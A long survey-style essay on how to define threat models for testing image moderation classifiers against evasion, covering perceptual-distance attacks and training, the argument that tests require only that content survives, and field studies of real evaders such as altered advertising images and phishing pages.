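$$f(\tilde{x}) \ne y \quad \text{and} \quad d(x,\tilde{x}) \le \varepsilon$$

An attack bounded by LPIPS has the same form as a norm-bounded attack, but the search is much harder. In an infinity-norm ball, PGD can adjust each pixel value and clip it to the allowed range separately. That doesn't work with LPIPS, because a change to one pixel affects many activations, and its effect on the distance depends on the other pixels.

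The set of images that LPIPS permits is also not convex, unlike a norm ball, so a mixture of two permitted images may not itself be permitted. For example, copies of a photograph shifted slightly left and slightly right might both be inside the set, while their average, a blurred double image, is outside. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) notes that existing forms of PGD mostly can't handle such distances because no simple formula gives the nearest permitted image.

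Laidlaw and colleagues built two attacks that work around the problem. Perceptual projected gradient descent (PPGD) keeps the two stages of ordinary PGD, a step and a projection, but approximates both. Near the current image, a small pixel change δ moves the activations by about Jδ, where J is a matrix of slopes called the Jacobian. The step therefore solves

$$\max_{\delta:\,\|J\delta\|_2 \le \eta} \; \delta \cdot \nabla \hat f$$

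Here ∇f̂ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and η is the step size measured in LPIPS. The exact solution points along (JᵀJ)⁻¹∇f̂, which gives more weight to pixel changes that raise the loss a lot and move the activations little. JᵀJ is too large to invert, so PPGD approximates the solution with five iterations of a standard linear solver. If the new image exceeds the distance budget, the attack moves it back towards the original until it no longer does.

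The Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA) allows the search to leave the permitted set but charges for doing so:

$$\max_{\tilde x} \; L(f(\tilde x),y) - \lambda \max\big(0,\; \|\phi(\tilde x)-\phi(x)\|_2 - \varepsilon\big)$$

With a budget of 0.5, an image at a distance of 0.4 incurs no penalty. An image at 0.7 incurs a penalty of 0.2λ, which is 0.002 when λ is 0.01 and 20 when λ is 100. LPA starts with λ at 0.01 and runs the search five times, multiplying λ by ten whenever a run ends outside the budget. If the last image is still too far away, LPA moves it within the budget.

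Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) is ordinary adversarial training with the LPIPS budget in place of the norm ball. Running the full LPA on every training image would take too long, so PAT uses a faster version that makes one run, with λ rising from 1 to 10, and skips the final correction. Some training images therefore exceed the budget, which makes the fast version unsuitable for testing. But skipping the correction seems to help training. When Laidlaw and colleagues added it on CIFAR-10, accuracy against the combined test attacks fell from 21.9% to 5.8%. Ten steps of the fast version take 21 forward and 11 backward passes through the network, compared with ten of each for PGD.

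### Which network measures the distance

The classifier under test is also a neural network, so its activations can supply φ too. Laidlaw and colleagues call an attack self-bounded if the classifier is used to measure the distance, and externally bounded if a separate network is used.

Training with a self-bounded attack avoids running a second network. The meaning of the distance then changes as the classifier learns, which could be a risk, but Laidlaw and colleagues found that even a network with random weights tracks human judgements better than the 2-norm does. On ImageNet-100, which has 100 of the ImageNet categories, self-bounded training gave somewhat better results against combined attacks than training with AlexNet. AlexNet did better on CIFAR-10 with a budget twice as large, but its advantage disappeared when they reduced that budget to make the comparison fairer.

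For testing, the separate network is clearly the better choice. A budget of 0.5 in AlexNet's activations allows the same changes to an image whichever classifier is tested, whereas the scale of a classifier's own activations varies between classifiers. Self-bounded tests can also make a classifier look far more robust than it is. One PAT-trained classifier kept at least 39.6% accuracy against LPA when the limit was set on its own activations, but only 2.4% when it was set on AlexNet's. Laidlaw and colleagues had halved the self-bounded budget to allow for the difference in scale, so scale alone probably doesn't explain the gap. A likelier reason is that a self-bounded test restricts changes to the classifier's activations, and an attacker can hardly change its answer without changing them.

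### What people noticed

Laidlaw and colleagues then checked their distance against human judgements. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, saw a photograph and an altered version of it in random order, each for one second, with a quarter-second blank screen in between. They then said whether the two images were the same or different. The researchers collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs.

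The study covered PPGD, LPA and five older attacks, each with a small, medium and large limit. The older attacks were noise with an infinity-norm limit, noise with a 2-norm limit, changes to the frequency components that JPEG files store, small spatial distortions, and recolouring. The table gives the share of answers in which participants said a pair of images was different.

| Attack | Small limit | Medium limit | Large limit |
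| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infinity norm (2, 4 and 8 levels) | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| 2-norm | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| JPEG | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| Spatial | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| Recolouring | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| PPGD (LPIPS 0.25, 0.5 and 1) | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| LPA (LPIPS 0.25, 0.5 and 1) | 14% | 27% | 45% |

For each attack and limit, Laidlaw and colleagues compared the average LPIPS distance with the share of "different" answers. The correlation was 0.94 with AlexNet-based LPIPS, higher than for SSIM, the 2-norm or any other network they tried. This is good evidence that LPIPS puts very different kinds of change on roughly one scale, but weaker evidence about individual pictures. The correlation uses only 21 averages, and averaging hides cases where LPIPS and people disagree.

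The study also shows that people can often see the threat model's changes. Laidlaw and colleagues describe LPA's images as imperceptible, but at the medium limit, which they use in their main tests, people noticed a difference 27% of the time, compared with only 4.1% for identical pairs. They noticed the recolouring attack at its medium limit 42% of the time. "Hard to notice" would be a fairer description of LPA's images. It also fits the usual norm budgets, since people noticed infinity-norm changes of 8 levels more often than LPA at 0.5.

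### Results on ImageNet-100

The main experiment tests whether a classifier trained only on perceptual attacks can resist kinds of change it was not trained on. Laidlaw and colleagues trained copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, in different ways and attacked each copy at the medium limits above. The third column is the union accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under all five older attacks.

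| Training | Unaltered images | All five attacks | Infinity norm | 2-norm | Spatial | LPA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Infinity-norm attacks | 81.7% | 0.5% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| 2-norm attacks | 75.3% | 12.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 22.8% | 0.5% |
| PAT, self-bounded | 72.6% | 32.5% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 51.3% | 2.4% |
| PAT with AlexNet | 75.7% | 25.5% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 39.0% | 1.6% |

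The classifier trained on infinity-norm attacks does best against those attacks and fails against almost all others. Self-bounded PAT is about 11 points less accurate against infinity-norm attacks, but it raises accuracy under spatial distortion from 4.6% to 51.3% and on the combined test of all five attacks from 0.5% to 32.5%. Training on a random choice of the five attacks at each step reached only 0.9% on the combined test.

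The clearest comparison is between PAT with AlexNet and 2-norm training. PAT matches the accuracy of 2-norm training on unaltered images and against 2-norm attacks, and is twice as accurate against the five attacks together. Its advantage therefore doesn't come at the expense of lower accuracy on unaltered images.

Laidlaw and colleagues explain the result by measuring the attacked images. Their pixel norms vary enormously between kinds of attack, so a norm ball large enough to hold them all would be too large to train on. Their LPIPS distances are similar, and a moderate LPIPS budget covers most of them. LPA also succeeded on nearly all the test images on which 2-norm or spatial attacks succeeded.

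On CIFAR-10, the benefit over training directly on the attacks was smaller. Self-bounded PAT reached 21.9% accuracy against four attacks together, compared with 21.4% for training on the worst of the four at each step. But PAT took a quarter of the time and used none of the four attacks in training.

On ImageNet-100, self-bounded PAT classified 72.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 89.1% after normal training. That drop matters for a platform because most uploads are unaltered. PAT also had only 2.4% accuracy under LPA, an attack within the threat model it is meant to defend against. PAT therefore made the classifier more resistant to several known attacks, but not robust to hard-to-notice changes in general.

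Liang and colleagues showed in 2023 that even this low figure could fall further. They attacked a PAT-trained classifier released by Laidlaw and colleagues, again with an LPIPS budget of 0.5, using a general-purpose optimiser that works with almost any distance. Their attack fooled the classifier on every image in the ImageNet-100 validation set within that budget, while LPA succeeded on 97.0% of the images and PPGD on only 38.5%. A tester who used only PPGD would have reported a robust accuracy above 60% when the true figure was zero.

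Liang and colleagues also searched for the smallest LPIPS distance at which the classifier failed on each of 85 images. It was always far below 0.5, and they conclude that the budget of 0.5 is too large. That conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a small distance shows that the classifier is fragile, and a budget meant to describe human sight shouldn't depend on that. A better reason to lower the budget is that people noticed LPA's changes in 27% of answers.

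### What work from 2025 and 2026 has added

The results of Laidlaw and colleagues date from 2020 and 2021, and some later work attacks the distance instead of the classifier. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that LPIPS is not robust to adversarial changes, and neither is DreamSim, a newer learned distance that combines three vision models and fine-tunes them on human judgements of similarity. This weakness matters more in a threat model than when LPIPS is used to grade ordinary pictures, because an attacker searches the permitted set for whatever fools the classifier, and can use any clearly altered image that the distance wrongly rates as close.

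Researchers have responded by making the distances harder to attack. R-LPIPS applies adversarial training to LPIPS. LipSim copies DreamSim into a network whose output can't change by more than its input does, so it is possible to prove limits on how far an attack can move the distance. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* starts instead from versions of CLIP trained to resist attack, and reports that they give more robust distances than R-LPIPS or LipSim. A tester who wants to use the perceptual threat model should probably start with one of these distances.

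Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, provide some of the best recent evidence for learned distances, though they propose an alternative. They applied 150 ordinary alterations, such as blur, fog and compression at five strengths, to 5,000 ImageNet pictures each. They treated these as safe, meaning that the picture keeps its correct label. Their unsafe changes were the differences between pictures from two categories. No infinity-norm limit could exclude the unsafe changes without also excluding many safe ones, but a limit on DreamSim, a learned distance, could exclude them while keeping most of the safe ones. The comparison uses averages for each alteration, so some individual pictures may fall on the wrong side of the limit.

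Their alternative, projected displacement, needs no human judgements of similarity. It takes example images from the other categories and asks how far a change δ moves the picture x towards any of them:

$$d_{\text{PD}}(x,\delta) = \max_{u} \frac{\max(\langle \delta,u\rangle,\,0)}{g(x,u)}$$

Each u is the direction from x to an example from another category, ⟨δ, u⟩ is how far the change δ moves x in that direction, and g is half the distance to the example. Moving the teapot photograph halfway towards a photograph of a bus gives a value of at least 1. Heavy random noise gives a low value because it doesn't point towards any of the examples. The set of permitted images is convex, so an attack can find the nearest permitted image exactly, which it can't do with LPIPS or DreamSim.

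Muthukumar and colleagues also let the tester count only the pixels that belong to the main object. In one of their examples, a change to the background alone scores 1.4 by the ordinary measure and 0 by this one. Both versions would be harder to use for moderation than for ImageNet, where every category has examples. One of a moderation classifier's categories is everything the platform permits, and no small set of examples represents that well.

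Researchers have also tested whether models that see more like people are harder to attack. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared many vision models and found only a weak correlation on average, although a few tests of human-likeness did predict robustness well. Reznik and colleagues found that classifiers with good infinity-norm scores still draw category boundaries in different places from people. They leave open whether classifiers that are robust by other definitions would match people more closely, and testing PAT-trained classifiers would be an obvious next step.

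Several recent papers use perceptual measures more modestly than Laidlaw and colleagues did. *DASH* (2025) limits its attacks by SSIM, but more often the attacker works under a norm budget and the paper reports LPIPS as an additional measurement. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026), spreading a change over more pixels lowered the median LPIPS of one attack by about 68%. The paper treats this as lower measured distortion and makes no claim about what people would see. *RAID* and *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* are equally careful. The caution seems right. If the distance can fail to match what people see, somebody has to look at the altered pictures before the tester counts them as failures, so a perceptual test loses one of the main advantages of a small norm ball.

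### Changes that anyone can see

Laidlaw and colleagues deliberately exclude changes that people notice from their perceptual threat model. An unrestricted threat model, by contrast, includes every image that people put in one category and the classifier puts in another. Their example of an attack that only the unrestricted model includes is the adversarial patch, a conspicuous area added to a picture to make the classifier mislabel it. None of their five test attacks uses a patch, so the union accuracy of 32.5% doesn't measure robustness to patches.

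The same applies to the sticker over the teapot's spout. A reviewer would see the sticker at once and still recognize the teapot. A classifier could label every image within the LPIPS budget correctly and still let this one through.

A tester could raise the budget until it admits the sticker. Muthukumar and colleagues' results suggest that this might work to some extent, because their DreamSim limit allowed many obvious alterations while still excluding pictures of something else. But a budget that large no longer restricts the attack to changes people can't see. It only roughly estimates whether the picture still shows a teapot, which a person can judge directly.

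## The case for requiring only that the content survives

If a person can judge whether an altered photograph still shows a teapot, a tester could use that judgement as the rule instead of a distance limit. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) give the main argument for doing so in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They counted well over fifty papers on defences that used much the same norm-bounded rules, often citing security as the reason, and knew of none that had applied those rules to secure a real system. They don't object to studying small changes to learn about neural networks.

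"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (Gilmer et al., 2018) defines an adversarial example as any input that an attacker designs to make a model err, without mentioning the size of the change. Goodfellow (2018), a co-author of that paper who coined the term, prefers this definition but notes that researchers have never agreed on a standard one.

### Five action spaces

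An attacker's action space is the set of inputs the attacker may submit. Gilmer and colleagues describe five action spaces, which differ in whether the attacker must start from a given input and in which requirements the submitted input must meet.

| Action space | Starting point | Requirement | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Given | Nobody can tell the result from the original | A teapot photograph with noise too faint to see (they found no real case) |
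| Content-preserving perturbation | Given | The content is still there | A pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Free choice | A person would take it for a real input | A banned visitor in disguise passes a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
| Content-constrained input | Free choice | It carries a certain kind of content | A spammer sends any email that delivers the advertisement |
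| Unconstrained input | Free choice | None | A thief shows a stolen phone's face lock whatever will open it |

Two of these matter most for moderation. A harasser who wants to post a compromising picture of a particular person needs a content-preserving change, because the picture must still clearly show that person. Someone who wants to get any objectionable picture onto the site, whom Gilmer and colleagues call a content troll, faces only a content constraint. In the teapot example, an uploader limited to content-preserving changes can recolour the photograph or put a sticker on it, while a content troll can also replace it with a different teapot, a drawing or a generated image. A test against content trolls therefore needs a wide range of both starting pictures and alterations.

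The troll's simplest option is to submit unaltered pictures until the classifier gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. If adversarial training raised a classifier's miss rate on such pictures from 10% to 15%, the troll's chance of getting at least one of ten teapot pictures through would rise from about 65% to 80%. A defence that lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures can therefore help the troll even while it hinders the harasser.

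Goodfellow disagrees with the other authors about how much weight to give such errors, and sets out an alternative view in the same paper. An ordinary test set doesn't represent the conditions a deployed model meets, and attackers care whether an error is easy to find and works repeatedly. The right choice of model then depends on how often attackers turn up. Suppose an undefended classifier misses 10% of ordinary teapot pictures and every attacked one, while a defended classifier misses 15% and 60%. If a share q of teapot uploads are attacks of the tested kind, the defended classifier misses fewer overall when

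$$0.15(1-q) + 0.60q < 0.10(1-q) + 1.00q$$

which means when q is above about 11%. In the paper's own example, using real models, one defence was worth having only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. A platform would also have to count the wrongful flags that each classifier causes.

### The argument from real attackers

The case for the content rule rests on four premises:

1. A threat model meant for security should describe attackers who exist.
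2. The people who view prohibited content tolerate visible changes to it.
3. Nobody has found a real system in which the attacker's changes must be indistinguishable.
4. Attackers choose the cheapest method that works.

If all four are true, a test limited to small changes leaves out the alterations that a platform is most likely to face.

Gilmer and colleagues ask for little realism, only that a security paper motivate its rules with at least one real system. They praise a study that describes how spammers misspelled words to get past filters and presents a filter that coped with the misspellings. But attackers adapt, so a threat model copied from known attacks may be too narrow.

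*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons to test robustness that don't involve an attacker: finding rare failures and measuring how far machines still are from human abilities. If a system fails on one in a billion random inputs, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but a deliberate search might find one. A platform testing its resistance to evasion still needs to consider a realistic attacker.

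The boxing match is the best example of viewers tolerating visible changes. They want to see the fight, so they will put up with a cropped picture, a large border or a recording of somebody's television. Listeners tolerate audible changes to music too. Saadatpanah, Shafahi and Goldstein (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Copyright Detection Systems*, altered songs so that YouTube's copyright filter no longer identified them, though a listener still easily could. One version of their attack could require a larger change than the other yet sound more natural, so the size of the change was a poor guide to how much a listener would mind.

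People who receive a harasser's picture didn't ask for it, and they may report an image that is obviously doctored. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack may last longer and be easier to deny, but they treat this as a bonus, because an attacker who can't make an invisible change can still try a visible one. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, adds that nobody can check every input to a system that runs at scale, so attackers can wait until no one is looking. Waiting works better against an unattended camera than on a social network, where people see the picture after the classifier has passed it. Field evidence is needed to show how much real evaders worry about being noticed.

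### The search for a case that requires invisibility

Gilmer and colleagues reviewed the examples other papers had used to justify limiting attackers to small changes. In one, someone alters a cheque so that a bank's machine reads a larger amount. A teller who compares the image with the transaction would spot the mismatch and reverse the payment. An ordinary forgery, which fools people too, may therefore serve the criminal better. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that they had found no compelling example, which is weaker than saying that none exists, and other researchers have proposed some.

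In *AdVersarial*, Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) answer Gilmer and colleagues directly with the example of ad-blockers that recognise advertisements by their appearance. The ad-blocker runs in the user's browser, so an advertising network can take it apart and study the classifier. The network has to get particular advertisements through without the user noticing anything odd. Tramèr and colleagues fooled all seven of the visual classifiers they tested with slightly altered images. This is a real conflict with money at stake, and probably the best counterexample. However, the user never sees the original advertisement, so the altered one only has to look like a normal advertisement, a looser requirement than being indistinguishable from the original.

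*Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical clinic that wants an insurer's algorithm to confirm a diagnosis the patient doesn't have. The simplest fraud is to submit a scan from someone who has the disease. But X-rays and retinal images are often as individual as fingerprints, so the insurer could compare the scan with the patient's earlier ones. A subtle change to the patient's own scan would pass that check. The scenario relied on a prediction about how insurers would use algorithms, and the check requires only that the patient's identifying features survive. Still, it shows how a defender can make subtle changes more attractive by blocking cruder ones.

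Even when an attack must go unnoticed, people have to decide what the noise budget should be. For *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six US election security experts looked at physical examples of attacks and decided by majority vote which levels of noise were imperceptible. For the infinity norm, they chose 16/255, twice the usual budget for CIFAR-10.

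These cases show that going unnoticed matters in some systems. But none of them involves people uploading prohibited pictures to a platform, so they do little to weaken the argument about moderation.

### What an attack costs

The premise about simple methods comes from a stop sign example. Researchers had shown that carefully designed alterations to the sign could fool a self-driving car's vision system. Gilmer and colleagues reply with a photograph of a knocked-over stop sign. Knocking over a sign takes no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light and from any angle, and already happens.

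Gilmer and colleagues also tried some simple attacks on a classifier for MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. In 2018 this classifier had the best defence against infinity-norm changes on MNIST, and nobody had broken it with changes within its size limit. They drew lines across each digit in random directions until the classifier made an error, which took a median of 6 queries. A second attack, which changed only background pixels, reduced its robust accuracy to 0%. People could still read the digits after both attacks. Digits are much simpler than photographs, so these results demonstrate the idea but provide little evidence of how a moderation classifier would handle visible obfuscation.

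Whether a method is cheap also depends on how often the attacker uses it. Suppose preparation costs s, each attempt costs c and an attempt succeeds with probability p. The expected cost of getting n pictures through is

$$s + \frac{nc}{p}$$

In an invented example, a sticker needs no preparation and works one time in six, while a program that computes small pixel changes takes ten hours to set up and works half the time. Each attempt takes one minute with either method. For one picture, the sticker takes 6 minutes on average and the program 602. The totals are equal at 150 pictures, and beyond that the program is faster. If the site bans accounts after failed attempts, both methods take more effort, but the increase is larger for the sticker because it fails more often. Visible changes therefore take less effort for the occasional uploader, while computed ones may take less for an organised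 group or for anyone who can download a finished tool.

AI is reducing the expertise attackers need. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could break published defences against adversarial examples on their own. The paper's agent broke 75% of the defences written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research code, and a stronger model reached 21% on the real ones. Those results date from March 2025, and models have improved greatly since. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues more broadly that attackers who use AI agents don't need to be experts and can probe thousands of targets at almost no extra cost. Those targets include small, specialised systems that used to be too much trouble to attack.

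If computed attacks became easier to carry out, the case for testing visible changes first would be weaker. The content rule would still hold, because a change that nobody can see also preserves the content, so the rule already permits these attacks along with the stickers.

### What "content" means under a written policy

For a digit or an ImageNet photograph, the content is whatever the label names. Borji defines the wider set of attacks on this basis. If f is the classifier and g gives the correct label, as experts would determine it, then an altered image x′ is adversarial when

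$$g(x') = g(x) \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') \ne g(x)$$

In moderation, the correct label comes from a written policy. Let r(x) = 1 if reviewers who apply the policy find that the picture breaks it, and f(x) = 1 if the classifier flags it. An altered picture is a valid evasion when

$$r(x') = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') = 0$$

An uploader who has to post one particular picture also needs the result to show whatever made that picture worth posting. Whether or not the uploader needs a particular picture, the change has to preserve the violation, which may not be the same as the object in the picture.

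Suppose the imaginary platform narrows its ban on teapots to pictures that offer one for sale. Someone uploads a photograph of the red teapot next to a card that reads "Teapot, £10, message me". The table shows what happens if the classifier allows altered versions of this photograph.

| Alteration | Teapot visible? | Breaks the rule? | If the classifier passes it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sticker over the spout | Yes | Yes | Valid evasion |
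| Card cropped out | Yes | No | Correct decision |
| Card changed to "Teapot, not for sale" | Yes | No | Correct decision |
| Teapot replaced by a closed box, card unchanged | No | Yes | Valid evasion |
| Card blurred until some readers can't make it out | Yes | Reviewers disagree | Depends on how the test treats disagreement |

A tester who only checked for a teapot would wrongly count the cropped picture as a successful attack and miss the closed box. Measuring distance from the original photograph doesn't help either. Replacing the teapot with a box leaves the violation in place but alters far more of the photograph than rewriting the card, which removes the violation much as two changed words made Meta's misleading headline true.

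Some violations also depend on facts that aren't in the picture. A compromising photograph may break a rule against harassment only because the person in it never agreed to its publication. If the uploader blurs the face until the person is unrecognisable, the picture may no longer break that rule but may still break one against nudity. Testers therefore have to name the rule a test covers and give the judges the same caption and background information for every version of a picture.

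### A permitted set without a formula

A drawback of the content rule is that nobody can write down which images it permits. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that no obvious function can decide whether a change has preserved the content. A blog post about their paper, foldl.me's *Motivating the rules of the game for adversarial example research*, explains why. A content-preserving change keeps the image within the set that an observer would treat as the same for a given task. Describing that set may be as hard as working out how the observer does the task, and a program that could do the task the way the observer does would already be the correct classifier.

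Moderation has the same circular problem. If a platform had a program that calculated r perfectly, it could use that program as its classifier, so f would equal r for every picture and no valid evasion could exist. Platforms need to test their classifiers because they don't have such a program.

Certification fails for the same reason. A proof of robustness would have to show that f(x′) = 1 for every picture x′ with r(x′) = 1. Proof methods that work for norm balls start from an exact description of the permitted set, such as the lowest and highest value of each pixel. Here only people can decide whether a picture belongs to the set, and they have to judge each picture individually.

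Projected displacement, Muthukumar and colleagues' measure of how far a change moves an image towards other categories, has this limit too. Its exact form assumes a perfect labelling function, and the example images are only a substitute for one. Gilmer and colleagues point out that learned perceptual distances have a related problem, because the best measures of whether two images have similar content are neural networks, and the test is supposed to show whether neural networks can be trusted.

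The remaining option is to use human judges. They need to look only at the pictures that the tester submits as successful attacks, so the workload needn't be enormous. If a tester tries 1,000 alterations on each of 500 pictures and submits the best candidate for each, three judges per picture make 1,500 judgements instead of 1.5 million. Disagreement between judges is harder to deal with. Finlayson and colleagues note that even specialist radiologists often disagree about a scan, so a fraudster who picks borderline cases is hard to catch. An uploader can similarly pick pictures near the edge of a policy, and the test result will then depend partly on who the judges are and how the tester combines their answers.

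These difficulties help to explain why researchers prefer small changes. The forum post *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?* suggests that the subject became popular because one short equation defines it and it requires no knowledge of the application. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues accepted that norm-bounded rules are "highly limited", but valued them because they are well defined and because a classifier almost certainly has to be robust under them before it can be robust under more realistic rules.

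Having a formula hasn't always produced reliable results, though. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences later found to be weaker than first reported, and note that computing exact robustness within a norm ball is intractable in general. Standard attacks such as AutoAttack have since made those results more dependable, so this objection has less force now than in 2018. Tests under the content rule have no equivalent standard attack.

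Rando and colleagues contrast older attacks on image classifiers with attacks on language models. Turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog isn't an interesting attack on an image classifier, so researchers needed to limit how far the altered image could be from the original, and they used a p-norm. A harmful answer from a language model is a failure whatever the prompt was, so there is no original to measure from. Likewise, any teapot picture that the content troll gets through is a failure, whether or not it began as another picture, so a distance limit doesn't apply. The comparison supports the content rule for this kind of uploader, but it also means that moderation tests have the same problems as tests of language models, including attacks that are hard to search for automatically.

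One partial substitute for the human work is to measure the error rate on noisy images, which needs no search for the worst case. Gilmer and other researchers recommend this in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), where they present evidence that errors under small, deliberate changes and errors under random noise have the same underlying cause. If they are right, work on small changes and work on visible ones are less separate than the 2018 argument implies.

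The other substitute is to agree in advance on several families of alterations that preserve the content, such as borders, lines and changes of colour, and to keep at least one family out of the training data. The classifier's accuracy on that family roughly indicates how it will handle unfamiliar alterations. For the teapot advertisement, people would only have to check that each family leaves the offer readable. Gilmer and colleagues expect this to be more reliable than searching for the worst case, but they warn that random alterations fool classifiers less often than those an attacker has optimised, so the score will probably overstate accuracy against a determined evader.

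## Whether people evading moderation need their changes to go unnoticed

Gilmer and colleagues argued, mainly from examples, that people who evade filters can accept visible changes. Other researchers have since collected pictures and web pages made by real evaders, but this work shows what evaders do more clearly than what evaders need. An evader needs a change to go unnoticed only if the attack fails when somebody notices it, which depends on who is looking and what that person wants.

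"Unnoticed" can also mean different things. Suppose an uploader alters the teapot photograph and somebody sees the result:

- It is *identical to the original* if the person can't tell the two apart when they have both. Small norm and LPIPS budgets aim for this.
- It *looks unmodified* if a person who has never seen the original finds no sign of editing. A red teapot turned blue can pass.
- It is *not suspicious* if the person may see the editing but thinks nothing of it, as with a decorative border.

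### Altered advertising pictures on two Chinese platforms

*Stealthy Porn*, by Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019), is the field study closest to the question. They looked for sexual pictures that advertisers had altered to get past filters and that carried contact details for a product or website. Between March and August 2018 they downloaded 4,042,698 pictures from two Chinese sites that ban explicit content, the discussion site Baidu Tieba and the microblogging service Sina Weibo.

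The researchers' program kept the pictures that contained text or a QR code, located the people in each one, and ran a specially trained classifier on each person separately. Checking each person separately works because advertisers usually leave some part of the picture clear, since hiding everything would lose them their audience. The program then ran four existing detectors, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, and kept only the pictures that at least one missed.

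That left 4,353 pictures, or about one in 930. In a test on 500 labelled pictures, 91% of those the program flagged had been altered, and it found 85% of the altered pictures. Half of the test pictures were altered, so the 91% doesn't apply to a collection in which hardly any are. Yuan and colleagues describe the pictures they found as confirmed, though.

The alterations were easy to see. Noise appeared in 48.9% of the pictures, something covering part of the scene in 34.8%, rotation in 24.9% and blur in 19.0%. Many pictures combined several kinds of alteration. The alterations were also effective, with 35.6% of the pictures passing all four detectors. The program discarded every picture that all four caught, so the detectors' overall miss rates must be lower than this sample suggests. These findings fit the account of real uploads in *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations*.

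Yuan and colleagues then searched the collection for pictures that looked almost unaltered and still passed all four detectors, but found none. Their program could probably have caught such pictures. When they made 200 to test it, using a standard method for computing small changes that would fool Yahoo's detector, the program flagged 196.

The search was too strict, though, because it required pictures to pass all four detectors, while someone posting on Tieba only has to fool Tieba. Shi and colleagues' altered images fooled other models less than 4% of the time. If 4% of the subtly altered pictures in this collection passed all four detectors, the collection could contain up to about 75 subtly altered pictures, or 1.7% of the total, even though the search found none. If only 1% passed, the limit rises to about 300, or 7%. Both are 95% upper limits and assume that the pictures are independent.

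The 4,353 pictures aren't independent. The three largest advertising campaigns account for 2,458 of them, so the result mostly reflects the choices of a few groups. These groups post on a scale that should make computed changes worthwhile, yet they used changes that anyone could see. One picture appeared 4,171 times on Tieba, posted by 251 users, and 1,238 pictures in the largest campaign were variants of a single image.

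Getting caught doesn't seem to have stopped the advertisers either. By the end of August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts that posted the pictures. The advertisers had taken over some of their accounts from ordinary users, so they lost little when one of those was banned. On Weibo, 399 of 472 accounts were still active.

It is uncertain how far this applies outside China. Yuan and colleagues found only 6 such pictures among 80,000 on Twitter, and they suggest that strict censorship gives advertisers in China more reason to alter their pictures. The study also covers only advertisers, whose pictures have to attract attention.

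### Phishing pages that confused a detector

Most of the newer field evidence comes from phishing, where fake web pages imitate known companies to steal passwords. Some phishing detectors use image classifiers to recognise company logos and page designs, so their developers face a problem similar to a moderation team's.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) draws on a security company's records of its detector for July 2022. The detector had analysed hundreds of thousands of pages. Among those aimed at the 40 most commonly imitated sites, it could not confidently classify 9,174 and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers went through screenshots of these pages and stopped when they had found 100 possible adversarial examples, after about 4,600 pages. Most of the rest had been hard to classify because they looked unlike anything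 in the detector's training data.

The 100 candidate pages used simple methods. The company name appeared in an altered style on 25 pages, 23 had blurred logos and 20 used cropping, while others left out the logo or the name. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that such tactics are unlikely to come from gradient computations, but say they can't be certain because only the attacker knows how a page was made.

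This study provides much weaker evidence about subtle attacks than about crude ones. A successful computed attack would often make the detector confident that a page was harmless, and such a page would never have reached the analysts. The researchers also chose their candidates by eye, so they could easily have missed a page with an invisible change.

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, avoid the first of these problems. They collected 451,514 pages from July 2021 to July 2023, using a list of phishing addresses that security firms, banks and internet providers share. They then ran detectors on the pages, so the failures they studied include pages that a detector confidently cleared. They examined 6,000 failures by hand and name three main tactics: exploiting weak points in the detector's sequence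 of steps, imitating harmless logos, and making simple edits such as changing a logo's colour or removing it.

Computed changes would have worked too. Ji and colleagues found in tests that both visible edits and computed changes to logos could badly weaken the detectors that rely on them. If phishers mostly stick to simple edits, it is more likely because these take little effort and work well enough.

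Neither study shows that phishers don't care about being noticed, because how someone makes a change doesn't determine how visible it is. Apruzzese and colleagues also describe a 2021 contest in which entrants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors without altering how the pages looked. Four teams got every page past every detector. The winners used their knowledge of web code to make changes visitors couldn't see, without needing gradients.

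### How the rest of the platform affects the choice

Apruzzese and colleagues also describe how Facebook fights spam, which helps explain why uploaders might not bother with computed changes. Facebook checks each post in four layers. It looks first for automated activity, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for unusual behaviour, and classifies the content last.

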